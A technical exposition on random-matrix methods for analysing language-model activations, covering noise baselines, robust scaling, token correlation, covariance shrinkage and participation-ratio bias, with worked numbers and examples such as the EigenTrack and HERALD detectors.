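In the running example, each noise vector contributes an eigenvalue of roughly its squared length divided by n, or about 64. If one of the 64 vectors is twice as long as the others, its squared length is 16,384 and it contributes an eigenvalue of about 256, which is larger than the 85 produced by the spike of 17.

A bulk-edge test will therefore count the long vector as a direction. Shuffling will do the same, because it raises the edge only from 81 to 85. Sign flipping correctly rejects the long vector, but every flipped copy has a leading eigenvalue of about 256. A real direction with an eigenvalue of 85 therefore cannot pass if the test compares it with that leading eigenvalue.

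Pooled tokens can differ in length far more than the noise model predicts. In gemma-3-27b-it, Chen and colleagues found a peak value of about 696,000 in a vector whose median coordinate was 31. That one coordinate makes the vector roughly 200 times longer than it would otherwise be. Task prompts read at the same position should differ less, but the differences are easy to measure. If the spread in squared length is well above the 2% expected of noise, the equal-variance formula is unsafe. The leading eigenvector of the inner-product matrix G, which has one weight per prompt, also shows whether a single prompt dominates. When a direction involves the whole sample, the largest squared weight is typically about 10%. If one prompt has 80% or 90%, the component describes that prompt.

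Row normalisation removes the problem by dividing each centred vector by its length. This has little effect on weak directions but compresses strong ones, because a prompt far out along a strong direction has a longer vector. With a spike of 1,025, a prompt two standard deviations from the mean along that direction has about twice the usual squared length, so normalising halves its squared score relative to a prompt at the mean.

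Robust scatter estimators refine the same idea. The best known, Tyler's M-estimator, starts from an estimate of the covariance, gives each vector x a weight of 1/(xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x), recomputes the estimate, and repeats until the weights settle. If the starting estimate is the identity matrix, the first round is the same as row normalisation. The later rounds need the inverse of Σ̂, and for continuous data the method has a solution only when n exceeds d. A regularised version mixes in some of the identity matrix, whose share must be greater than 1 − n/d, or 98.4% for the running example's 64 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. When the vectors are exactly perpendicular, the regularised estimator gives every prompt the same length, just as row normalisation does. The extra computation therefore gains very little in the running example.

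Biwhitening handles long rows and large coordinates together. Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021), in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, rescale a matrix's rows and columns so that the noise variance averages 1 in each row and each column. They find the scaling factors with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately adjusts the rows and the columns until both meet this condition. Under their conditions the noise then follows the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, and the method keeps every singular value above √n + √d. For the running example this cut-off is 8 + 64 = 72, which corresponds to the eigenvalue edge of 72²/64 = 81. In a simulated 300 × 1,000 count matrix with ten hidden components, the original eigenvalues showed no clear gap, but after biwhitening exactly ten stood well above the edge.

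The method was designed for counts, where an entry's mean determines its variance. This does not hold for activations. Hong and colleagues adapted the method to general data by using each squared entry as an estimate of that entry's variance. In their simulations, only the adapted method and sign flipping still counted correctly when the noise varied strongly between blocks of the matrix. The adapted method's false-positive rate on pure noise was 8% for 500 × 300 matrices and 3% for 60 × 5,000.

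Biwhitening also makes the results harder to interpret, because the eigenvectors describe the rescaled data and the rescaling can reveal components that were hidden in the noise. A more serious problem for activations is that biwhitening assumes the noise entries are independent. It can equalise the variances of coordinates but can't remove correlations between them, so it doesn't remove the slowly decaying background.

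### Tokens from one prompt

Pooling tokens seems to solve the problem of small samples. Sixty-four prompts of 100 tokens give 6,400 vectors, which lowers γ from 64 to 0.64 and the noise edge from 81 to 3.2. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose that in every direction the correlation between adjacent tokens is 0.9 and that it falls geometrically with distance, to 0.81 at two tokens apart, 0.73 at three, and so on. Estimating a variance involves squared values, and for normally distributed activations the squares of adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81. The effective number of observations is then about

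$$6400 \times \frac{1-0.81}{1+0.81} \approx 670 .$$

Using the effective number, 670, in place of 6,400 raises γ to 6.1 and the edge to 12, which is still too low. Silverstein's equation, with the correlations between tokens in place of the unequal variances between directions, gives an edge of about 16. The edge is higher because the effective number describes how well the sample estimates the variance in one fixed direction, whereas the leading eigenvector is fitted to the sample and so aligns with its slowest fluctuations. A researcher who counts tokens as independent will mistake many noise eigenvalues between 3.2 and 16 for structure.

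The value of 0.9 is an illustration. The real correlation differs between directions, because part of speech changes from word to word while the topic lasts for the whole prompt. Extra tokens add no information about anything constant within a prompt, because the sample still contains only 64 values of it. Suppose half of the noise variance in each direction is constant within a prompt and half is new at each token. The constant half alone produces 63 noise eigenvalues between about 25 and 41, which all look like real directions if the assumed edge is 3.2.

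The safest remedy is to use one vector per prompt, taken at a fixed position or averaged over the tokens. This returns γ to 64 but discards all the sample's information about variation within prompts. For a task direction this is often a small loss, since researchers usually want to study differences between prompts.

Averaging brings a complication of its own, because prompts reuse the same words. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, analyses a simplified model in which each token's vector comes from a fixed table with V random entries, and a fixed set of attention weights averages the tokens of each sequence. The noise eigenvalues of the averaged vectors don't follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their distribution combines two such laws, one for the number of sequences, with ratio γ = d/n, and one for the vocabulary, with ratio δ = d/V. Scaled to an average variance of 1, the upper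 edge is the smallest value over positive ψ of

$$\frac{(1+\psi)(1+\delta\psi)(1+\gamma\psi)}{\psi}.$$

With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, δ is 0.03 and the edge in the running example rises only from 81 to 81.3. But prompts for a narrow task may use only a few hundred different tokens. With 512 different tokens, δ is 8 and the edge rises to 122, so a test that doesn't account for repeated tokens would report false directions.

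A signal in Seddik's model has to pass two detection thresholds, one set by the vocabulary and one by the number of sequences. If it fails the first, collecting more sequences doesn't help. The model has no trained layers and uses the same attention weights for every sequence, so the figure of 122 shouldn't be applied directly to the hidden layers of a real network. A similar vocabulary limit probably exists there, though, because prompts that reuse the same words and templates vary less than independent noise.

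Researchers who need to keep all the tokens can use blockwise sign flips, treating each coordinate's values within one prompt as a block. Hong and colleagues tested a blockwise version on noise that was correlated within blocks of 25 observations and 15 features. Only this version counted the single real component correctly at every level of correlation they tried. Estimating and removing the correlations first helped the other methods when the correlations were moderate. With 60 observations in 5,000 dimensions, this step made no significant difference, perhaps because the estimates were too poor.

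Blockwise flips can account for dependence between tokens but not for the correlated background. To preserve the correlations between coordinates, a block would have to include every coordinate. Flipping it would then flip whole rows, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, as explained earlier.

### Does layer normalisation make activations look like noise?

In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) argue that activations are close enough to the simple noise model for the Marchenko–Pastur law to serve as a baseline. Their main reason is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. They add that common training methods make activations only weakly correlated across dimensions, and that models have many hidden dimensions.

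The argument fails because LayerNorm centres the coordinates within each vector, while the law needs each coordinate to have zero mean across the sample. Suppose 30 tokens all have the same activation vector, whose 4,096 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, as LayerNorm requires. Without subtracting the sample mean, the covariance has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 4,096, where the law predicts 30 between 114 and 161. EigenTrack computes its eigenvalues without subtracting the mean of the tokens. LayerNorm does equalise the lengths of vectors, at least before its learned rescaling, so it helps with one of the four violations. But many recent models, including those in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families that EigenTrack uses, have RMSNorm instead, a variant that doesn't subtract the coordinate mean.

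Weak correlation isn't enough either. If one shared feature gives every pair of coordinates a correlation of 0.01 or −0.01, these individually negligible correlations together create a direction with variance 42, far above the detection threshold of 9 in the running example.

EigenTrack detects hallucinations (made-up answers) and inputs unlike those a model normally receives. At each generated token, it joins the activations of several layers into one long vector, then stacks the vectors of the most recent tokens into a window. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, and Ettori reports results with a window of 30. From each window, EigenTrack computes 22 features, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance between the observed spectrum and the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network, which can follow how these features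 change over time, then learns from labelled examples.

The detector works well on its benchmarks. Its best version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94 for hallucinations and between 0.86 and 0.96 for unusual inputs. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC for hallucinations was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the best competing detector.

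These scores don't show that the noise model is right, because a classifier trained on labels can use any feature that differs between the groups. If factual and hallucinated answers have different spectra, their distances from almost any fixed curve will differ. The groups may also differ in other ways. To produce hallucinations, Ettori and colleagues gave the models a passage with an unrelated question, so the detector might partly recognise that the question doesn't match the passage. To test the detection of unusual inputs, they compared general web questions with questions about European law.

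Hallucinated answers were closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law but also had larger leading eigenvalues, which the paper interprets as variance concentrating in a few directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucinating models drift towards noise, because equal-variance noise has the least concentrated spectrum possible. A direct check would be whether windows of ordinary text and simulated noise of the same size are similarly far from the law. The paper reports no such test.

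### A separate null for each layer

Even when scrambling is the right approach, the null distribution from one layer may be wrong for another. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play 144 simple two-player games, each presented in four forms. At every layer, they estimated one direction that tracked how strongly the payoffs favoured an action and another that separated the model's choices, then measured the angle between them.

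Models tend to choose the action that the payoffs favour, so the payoff and choice directions will be similar even if the activations contain nothing that links payoff to choice. The usual baseline of 90 degrees for unrelated directions is therefore wrong here. Ferraz and colleagues instead built a null distribution by reassigning the payoffs and choices to different games, keeping each game's payoffs and choices paired. They also kept the four forms of each game together, because these are repeated presentations and not independent observations. The median angle under this null was near 55 degrees.

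The width of the null distribution varied greatly from layer to layer. It tended to be wider in layers with a lower participation ratio, a soft count of the dimensions that the activations occupy, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98 in the four models. This is because random directions drawn from activations with participation ratio k typically have a cosine of about 1/√k. Chance therefore moves the angle between them about 1 degree from 90 degrees when k is 4,096, and about 18 degrees when k is 10.

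The permutation test changed the conclusion for one model. In the last layer of GPT-OSS-120B, the alignment between the two directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), although their angle of 39 degrees seems small compared with 90. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the angle was below the null range from layer 56 of 80 onwards, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was below the range from layer 37 onwards.

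The study's null applies to angles, but eigenvalue tests need the same precaution because the background spectrum that sets the noise edge also differs between layers. The main drawback is the computing time. Ferraz and colleagues drew 200 permutations per layer, or about 16,000 for an 80-layer model. They treated their findings about which layers first showed alignment as exploratory, because they had not corrected for testing so many layers.

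## How does shrinkage improve the estimate?

Sampling noise predictably makes the largest eigenvalues of S too large and, when d exceeds n, leaves most of the others at zero. Shrinkage replaces the sample eigenvalues with less extreme values, usually without changing the eigenvectors. The resulting estimate is far closer to Σ than S is and, unlike S, has an inverse. In the running example, though, the most common version of the method also shrinks the real direction until it almost vanishes.

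### The best mix of S and the identity

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, mix the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = wS + (1-w)\,m I .$$

Here m is the average population eigenvalue and w is a weight between 0 and 1. S is right on average but very noisy, while mI has almost no noise but ignores all structure. The best weight minimises the expected squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the entries of Σ̂ and Σ. To find it, split the error in two:

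$$\hat\Sigma - \Sigma = w(S-\Sigma) - (1-w)(\Sigma - mI).$$

Apart from a small effect of centring, S − Σ averages zero, so the cross term drops out when we square both sides and take the average. If ‖·‖² stands for the sum of squared entries, this leaves

$$E\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2 = w^2 B + (1-w)^2 A,$$

where A = ‖Σ − mI‖² measures how much structure the population has, and B = E‖S − Σ‖² measures the sampling error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

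$$w = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

A and B are unknown, but we can estimate both from the data. A + B is the expected value of ‖S − mI‖², so we can estimate it by computing ‖S − mI‖² with m set to the total sample variance divided by d. The estimate of B is the sum over prompts of ‖x_t x_tᵀ − S‖², divided by n², where x_t is the centred vector of prompt t. Ledoit and Wolf proved that the resulting mix is asymptotically the best possible as n and d grow together, without assuming any particular distribution.

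The estimate of B assumes that the vectors are independent. If a researcher pools tokens and counts each one as a separate observation, the estimate is too small and the method gives S too much weight.

### The spike almost vanishes

In the running example, A is 256, nearly all of it from the spike, whose variance exceeds the noise by 16. For normally distributed data, B is

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{n},$$

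where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is about 264,000, so the ideal weight on S is 256/264,500, or 0.00097. Linear shrinkage then moves the leading eigenvalue from 85 to 1.085, the noise edge from 81 to 1.081, and the zero eigenvalues to 1.003.

Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error of the whole matrix estimate from about 264,000 to 255.7. Almost all of this reduction comes from ignoring the sample covariance S, because giving S a weight of zero, which keeps only the sample's total variance, would reduce the error to 255.9.

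Linear shrinkage also can't help decide which eigenvalues are real. If v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then

$$\hat\Sigma v = \bigl(w\lambda + (1-w)m\bigr)v,$$

so v is an eigenvector of Σ̂ too, and a larger λ still gives a larger result. The eigenvectors and their order stay the same, and the leading one is still 67 degrees from the real direction. Every gap between eigenvalues shrinks by the same factor, so a test based on ratios of gaps, such as Onatski's, gives the same answer before and after.

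Yilun Chen and colleagues proposed a variant in 2010 called oracle approximating shrinkage, which the software package *Covariance* offers alongside the Ledoit–Wolf estimator. It assumes normally distributed data, for which the ideal weight is a known function of Σ. The method starts with a guess at Σ, computes the weight, forms the shrunk estimate and uses that as the next guess. The weights converge to a limit that has a closed form. For large d it is approximately

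$$1-w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)+(\operatorname{tr}S)^2}{(n+1)\left[\operatorname{tr}(S^2)-(\operatorname{tr}S)^2/d\right]}\right).$$

With the expected traces of the running example, this again gives a weight of 0.00097 on S. An estimate from a single sample could easily be off by half, but that hardly matters here because even tripling the weight would raise the leading eigenvalue only to 1.25.

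### One weight for every direction

The weight is so small because it compares A, which comes from one direction, with B, which adds up the errors in 16.8 million entries. The same weight applies to every eigenvalue, so when a stronger spike raises it, the noise eigenvalues shrink too little. The table shows both effects for d = 4096 and n = 64. The last column shows the result for a typical noise eigenvalue of 64, which should become about 1.

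| True variance (ℓ) | Weight on S | Leading eigenvalue, before → after | Best value for squared error | Noise eigenvalue of 64 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.001 | 85 → 1.09 | 3.4 | 1.07 |
| 257 | 0.18 | 321 → 59 | 206 | 12 |
| 1,025 | 0.71 | 1,089 → 775 | 965 | 46 |

With a spike of 257, linear shrinkage gives the real direction less than a third of its best value and leaves the noise directions at 12 times their true variance. With a spike of 1,025, it leaves most of the noise in the estimate.

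Bartz and Müller (2013), in *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, pointed out that the usual proof that the estimated weight is consistent limits how fast the eigenvalues and their spread can grow with the dimension, and that strong leading eigenvalues in real data often break those limits. They proved consistency under weaker conditions, but linear shrinkage still applies the same weight in every direction. Their remedy, orthogonal complement shrinkage, leaves the strongest directions unchanged and applies linear shrinkage only in the directions orthogonal to them. For the spike of 1,025, this would return the noise eigenvalues to about 1 and keep the leading one at 1,089, which is only 13% above its best value. For the spike of 17, it would be a mistake, because it would keep the leading eigenvalue at 85, which is far too high.

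### Other targets

The matrix mixed with S, called the target, doesn't have to be a multiple of the identity. For any fixed target T, the derivation gives the same formula with A = ‖Σ − T‖². The closer the target is to Σ, the smaller the error.

In the unequal background from the previous section, 256 directions have variance 8.5 and the other 3,840 have variance 0.5. If the target is a multiple of the identity, A is 15,360 and the best mix has an expected squared error of about 14,500. A researcher might instead know this background from a large sample of other text. If the task differed from it only by 16 extra units of variance along one direction, using the background as the target would reduce A to 256 and the expected squared error to slightly less than 256.

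This kind of target also changes the eigenvectors, since S and T generally have different ones. This change doesn't necessarily help find task directions. With a weight of about 0.001 on S, the leading eigenvectors of the mix would be essentially those of the background. A good target improves the covariance estimate by supplying information that the task sample lacks, but none of that information is about the task.

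A diagonal target, which keeps each coordinate's variance and sets the covariances to zero, suits activations with a few very large coordinates. If the target's variances are estimated from the same prompts as S, the errors in the two matrices are correlated, and the formula for w needs an extra term.

### A separate value for each eigenvalue

Linear shrinkage has only two adjustable numbers, the slope and intercept of a straight line. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d but lets each eigenvalue take its own new value. If the i-th value is δᵢ, the squared error is

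$$\Bigl\|\sum_i \delta_i u_i u_i^\top - \Sigma\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_i \left(\delta_i^2 - 2\delta_i\, u_i^\top\Sigma u_i\right) + \|\Sigma\|^2 ,$$

and the best choice is δᵢ = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ. As Ledoit and Wolf (2019), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, explain, this is the true variance along the sample eigenvector, whereas λᵢ is the variance in the same sample that determined the eigenvector. For the leading eigenvector of the running example it is 3.4, the variance to expect on held-out prompts.

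The same quantity corrects the explained variance of a principal component (Ledoit and Wolf, 2015). The leading component accounts for 2.1% of the sample variance, but its direction accounts for only 3.4/4112, or 0.08%, of the population variance.

Computing uᵢᵀΣuᵢ directly would require Σ. Ledoit and Péché (2011) showed that for large matrices it depends only on quantities that the sample eigenvalues reveal. Using h(λ), the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the n eigenvalues μ of the inner-product matrix, the ideal value for a nonzero eigenvalue λ is

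$$\delta(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda\,|h(\lambda)|^2}.$$

Inside the bulk, h is a complex number with absolute value |h|. For equal-variance noise, the Marchenko–Pastur equation rearranges to λh² − (λ + 1 − γ)h + 1 = 0. Its two solutions in the bulk are complex conjugates with product 1/λ, so |h|² = 1/λ and shrinkage returns every noise eigenvalue to exactly 1. For an eigenvalue produced by a spike, h = 1/ℓ, so the value that minimizes squared error is ℓ²/λ. In the example, the true eigenvalue is ℓ = 17 and the sample eigenvalue is five times as large, λ = 85, so the best value is 289/85 = 3.4, one fifth of the true eigenvalue.

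The zero eigenvalues need separate treatment. When d exceeds n, the sample provides no basis for distinguishing among the d − n directions with no sample variance. *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2021) therefore assigns each of them the average true variance across those directions. This average equals 1/((γ − 1)g), where g is the average of 1/μ over the n nonzero eigenvalues.

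For the unequal background above, g is 1/59.5, so the zero eigenvalues become 59.5/63 = 0.94. The true total variance is 4,096, so the 64 nonzero eigenvalues average 4.5 after shrinkage. The eigenvalue at the bulk edge shrinks from 107 to 6.2. Linear shrinkage gives nearly the same result, with 0.94 for the zeros, an average of 4.5 for the others and 6.9 at the edge. When there are few prompts and no spikes, the best curve is close to a straight line, so the more elaborate method improves the estimate only slightly.

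In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, nonlinear shrinkage had a larger advantage over linear shrinkage when there were more observations than dimensions. They used a population in which 20% of the eigenvalues were 1, 40% were 3 and 40% were 10. With 100 dimensions and 200 observations, the squared-error loss was 7.39 for linear shrinkage and 5.93 for nonlinear shrinkage, a reduction of 20%. With 200 dimensions and 100 observations, the loss was 11.77 for linear shrinkage and 11.36 for nonlinear shrinkage, a reduction of 3%. In this second case, the lowest loss attainable with the sample eigenvectors was 11.25, and a multiple of the identity matrix had a loss of 14.64.

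To compute the ideal values from data, Ledoit and Wolf find the population eigenvalues for which Silverstein's equation predicts sample eigenvalues closest to the observed ones. They then use these population eigenvalues to estimate the angles between sample and population eigenvectors. In the running example, the method would have to estimate 4,096 population eigenvalues from 63 nonzero sample eigenvalues, so its estimates could be far from the truth even if the theory is sound.

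A simpler method measures held-out variance, as in the test described earlier, and averages it over many splits of the sample. In their talk, Ledoit and Wolf say this is easy to program but too slow for much more than 1,000 dimensions, because it decomposes many large matrices. With 64 prompts, the inner-product shortcut avoids most of that computation. Eigenvectors computed from part of the sample are less accurate, so the method somewhat underestimates the variance along eigenvectors from the whole sample.

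### The best value depends on the loss

If the spiked model holds, a researcher can skip the search over population eigenvalues. The sample eigenvalue gives an estimate of the spike through the inverse of the earlier eigenvalue formula:

$$\ell = \frac{\lambda + 1 - \gamma + \sqrt{(\lambda - 1 - \gamma)^2 - 4\gamma}}{2}.$$

For λ = 85 and γ = 64, this gives (22 + 12)/2 = 17. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) shows that replacing 85 with 17 and setting all the other eigenvalues to 1 is right for some purposes and wrong for others. The estimated direction differs from the real one, so giving it the real direction's full variance puts much of that variance in the wrong direction.

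If η is the value given to the estimated direction and c² is its squared cosine with the real one, the squared error is

$$(\ell-1)^2 + (\eta-1)^2 - 2(\ell-1)(\eta-1)c^2 .$$

In the running example, c² = 0.15, so the estimated direction of the spike is poor. Leaving the leading eigenvalue at 85 gives an error of 6,909. Correcting it to 17, the spike's true variance, reduces the error to 435, but ignoring the direction altogether, with η = 1, gives a smaller error of 256. The best value, η = 3.4, gives 250.

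The best eigenvalue function depends on the loss. Donoho and colleagues worked out the best function for each of 26 losses, and the table shows four of these functions applied to the running example.

| Loss | What it measures | Best value for the leading eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm | The largest error in variance along any single direction | 17 |
| Squared error (Frobenius norm) | The sum of squared errors over all entries | 3.4 |
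| Stein's loss | Errors relative to the true variance in each direction | 1.16 |
| Nuclear norm | The sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the error matrix | 1 |

For the nuclear norm, it is best to discard the direction unless its squared cosine with the true direction exceeds one half, which requires a spike of about 67 here. In Ledoit and Wolf's analysis, squared error in the inverse covariance leads to the same formula as Stein's loss, so an analysis that divides by the covariance, such as rescaling activations to equal variance, would use a value near 1.16.

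None of these values makes the estimated direction more accurate. Even for the operator norm, using 17 reduces the largest error only to 14.8, compared with 16 for an estimate with no spike.

The estimates are also imprecise this close to the detection threshold. The leading eigenvalue is 85, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Moving it up or down by one standard deviation gives spike estimates between 13 and 20, and the values that minimize squared error then range from 2.1 to 4.7.

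Another problem with the operator-norm rule is that it jumps from 1 to 9 at the bulk edge. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise exceeds the edge in about one sample in six, and the rule then gives a noise direction a variance of at least 9. For an eigenvalue of 81.6, the 5% cut-off for noise, it gives 11.5, while the squared-error rule, which rises continuously from 1, gives 1.6. It is therefore safer to apply the operator-norm rule only to eigenvalues that have first passed a test.

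Donoho and colleagues assume that d is at most n, which would exclude every small task sample. Donoho and Feldman (2022) remove this restriction in *Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit*. They restate the operator-norm and squared-error rules for any fixed γ and prove separate results for γ growing without limit. The rules are simpler in the second setting, where the best operator-norm value is λ − γ + 1. For the running example, this simplified rule gives 22 where the general one gives 17, and the simplified squared-error rule gives 6.2 where the general one gives 3.4. For a spike of 257, the two squared-error rules nearly agree, giving 207 and 206. Donoho and Feldman recommend the general formulas because they are asymptotically optimal in both settings, which avoids having to decide which setting a given sample belongs to.

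The relative gain from these rules falls steadily as the spike grows. In Donoho and Feldman's limit, when the added variance equals γ (a spike of 65 here), the best rule halves the Frobenius-norm error compared with leaving the leading eigenvalue unshrunk and setting the rest to 1. For a spike of 257, it removes a fifth of the error.

All these rules require a background of equal variance, which activations don't have. Ledoit and Wolf tested what happens without it in simulations with 101 dimensions and 202 observations. They set one eigenvalue to 10 and half of the others to 1, and raised the remaining half from 1 to 5. Spiked-model shrinkage was nearly perfect when the background variances were equal and got steadily worse as they moved apart. Once the larger background variance reached 2.5, linear shrinkage did at least as well on all eight losses tested, and in one case spiked-model shrinkage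 did worse than the raw sample covariance. Nonlinear shrinkage captured nearly all the possible improvement throughout. This ranking may not hold for 64 prompts, because the simulations had twice as many observations as dimensions.

### Evidence from a harmful-prompt detector

Shrinkage has the clearest practical effect when a method needs the inverse of a covariance matrix. One example is HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts presented in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026). At each layer, HERALD uses linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts. This analysis multiplies the difference between the two groups' mean activations by the inverse of the within-group covariance, which gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary for other reasons. A small classifier then classifies each prompt by how its position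 along these directions changes from layer to layer.

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared several ways of inverting the covariance on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each method by F1, averaged over the harmful and safe classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Treatment of the covariance | All training data | 100 examples |
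|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal only | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge (a constant added to the diagonal) | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised the score by 25 points over the raw inverse. But in another comparison, the plain difference in means, which doesn't use the covariance at all, scored 85.8. Most of the 25 points therefore come from undoing the damage done by a bad inverse, and the covariance itself contributed about half a point. This is roughly what the running example would predict. When the weight on S is tiny, the shrunk covariance is almost a multiple of the identity, and multiplying by its inverse hardly changes the direction of the mean difference. (Real activations have a much less even background, so the weight in HERALD was probably larger.)

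The paper reports that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage with 100 examples and that the fixed ridge underperforms there, but its own figures show the ridge ahead by 2.1 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt treat a difference of 0.5 points as statistically significant. The ridge's lead is well above that threshold, while Ledoit–Wolf's 0.3-point lead on the full data is below it.

The ridge's lead is less surprising given how much the best eigenvalues depend on the loss. Ledoit and Wolf chose their weight to minimise squared error in the covariance matrix, but a detector needs a direction that separates two groups of prompts. A researcher with enough labelled prompts to hold some out can choose the ridge constant by its accuracy on them and test the plain mean difference on them too.

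## How many dimensions does a task occupy?

Researchers often reduce a list of eigenvalues to a single number of dimensions. One way is to pick a cut-off and count the eigenvalues above it, which gives a rank. Another is to count the leading components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, often 90%. A third is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

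which equals K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. A tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio, whereas it can raise the rank by one.

These counts can differ greatly even with unlimited data. Suppose the population has one real direction with variance 1,025, or 20% of the total, and variance 1 in the other 4,095 directions. A cut-off of 2 gives a rank of 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives 4,096. It takes 3,584 components to reach 90% of the variance, but the participation ratio is only 25. The ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones most of the weight, so a direction with a fifth of the variance keeps it at or below 25 however the rest is spread. If the real direction instead has variance 17, as in the running example, the ratio is 3,857, even though the task uses one direction in both cases.

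Measures of dimension also differ on real activations. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions. The participation ratio was 19, but capturing 90% of the variance took 723 components.

### Counts that follow the sample size

With few prompts, all three counts mostly reflect the number of prompts. The table gives their values for pure noise with equal variance in 4,096 directions.

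| Prompts (n) | Nonzero eigenvalues | Components for 90% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| 256 | 255 | 216 | 240 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 779 | 819 |
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 2,088 | 2,048 |
| Unlimited | 4,096 | 3,687 | 4,096 |

A cut-off at the noise edge, as in the tests on single eigenvalues, avoids counting noise, but the count still depends on n. In the running example, 64 prompts can reveal only directions with variance above 9, while 1,024 prompts can reveal those above 3. The count therefore includes only the directions detectable at that sample size, and the task may have more.

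Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, met the same problem with gradients, the vectors that indicate how to change a model's weights to reduce its error. They had planned to call the gradient covariance low-dimensional if at most 32 components held 90% of the variance in 32 gradients. As they point out, any 32 gradients would pass this test, because 32 vectors span at most 31 directions after centring. When they increased the sample from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 gradients, the median number of components needed across seven models rose from 23 to 46, 89 and 169, with no sign of levelling off. These counts were 18 to 26% below those for equal-variance noise, so the gradients did have some structure, but the original count of 23 was weak evidence of their dimension.

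The same check takes seconds for activations. If halving the number of prompts nearly halves the count, the count mainly reflects the sample size.

### A law for the participation ratio

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate formula for the bias. If the naive ratio is the one computed directly from the sample eigenvalues, then

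$$\frac{1}{\text{naive ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}} .$$

The smallest of the three quantities has the most influence. For a true ratio of 50, with n = 64 and d = 4096, the naive ratio is about 28.

The 1/d term corrects for measuring only a sample of the coordinates. Chun and colleagues designed the formula partly for brain recordings, where the measured neurons are a sample from a much larger population. A researcher can read every coordinate of a language model's activation vector, so the term drops out if the true ratio refers to the model's own d × d covariance. For pure noise, we can either keep the term and treat the true ratio as infinite, or drop it and use a true ratio of 4,096. Both give a naive ratio of about 63, which centring lowers to the 62 in the table.

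In the running example, adding the real direction, a spike of 17, lowers the naive ratio by less than 0.1. Reporting that "the task occupies about 63 dimensions" would therefore describe the sample size rather than the task.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use the equivalent noise baseline nd/(n + d) for tables of AI benchmark scores. Across 22 benchmarks, the baseline was within 10% of the values from scrambled data. They also show that a ratio shouldn't be read as a count of real components, since one coding benchmark had a ratio of 29 but only eight or nine components that stood out from the scrambled data.

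The formula assumes that the activation vectors have similar lengths. If one of 64 noise vectors is twice as long as the others, the naive ratio falls from 63 to 56.

### Leaving out each prompt's product with itself

A researcher could correct the naive ratio by subtracting 1/n from its inverse and inverting the result, which would turn 28 back into 50. This correction becomes sensitive to small errors when the true ratio is much larger than n, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For the pure-noise population, a 10% spread in the vectors' squared lengths would lower the estimate from the true ratio of 4,096 to about 2,500.

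Chun and colleagues remove the source of the bias instead. Ignoring centring for now, the sum of squared sample eigenvalues is

$$\operatorname{tr}(S^2) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2 ,$$

where i and j run over the prompts. If i and j are different prompts, the average of (xᵢᵀxⱼ)² is exactly the sum of the squared population eigenvalues, which is the quantity we want. If i and j are the same prompt, the term is that vector's squared length, squared again, and is usually far larger.

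For 64 noise vectors, each of the 64 products of a vector with itself adds about 4,096², or 16.8 million, to the sum. Each of the 4,032 products between different vectors adds about 4,096. The products of vectors with themselves therefore make up 98.5% of the sum, although they contain no information about whether different prompts vary along the same directions.

The correction drops these terms and divides by 4,032, the number that remain. It also replaces the numerator of the participation ratio, the squared total variance, with the average product of the squared lengths of two different prompts' activation vectors. The corrected ratio is then about 4,096²/4,096 = 4,096, which is the correct value.

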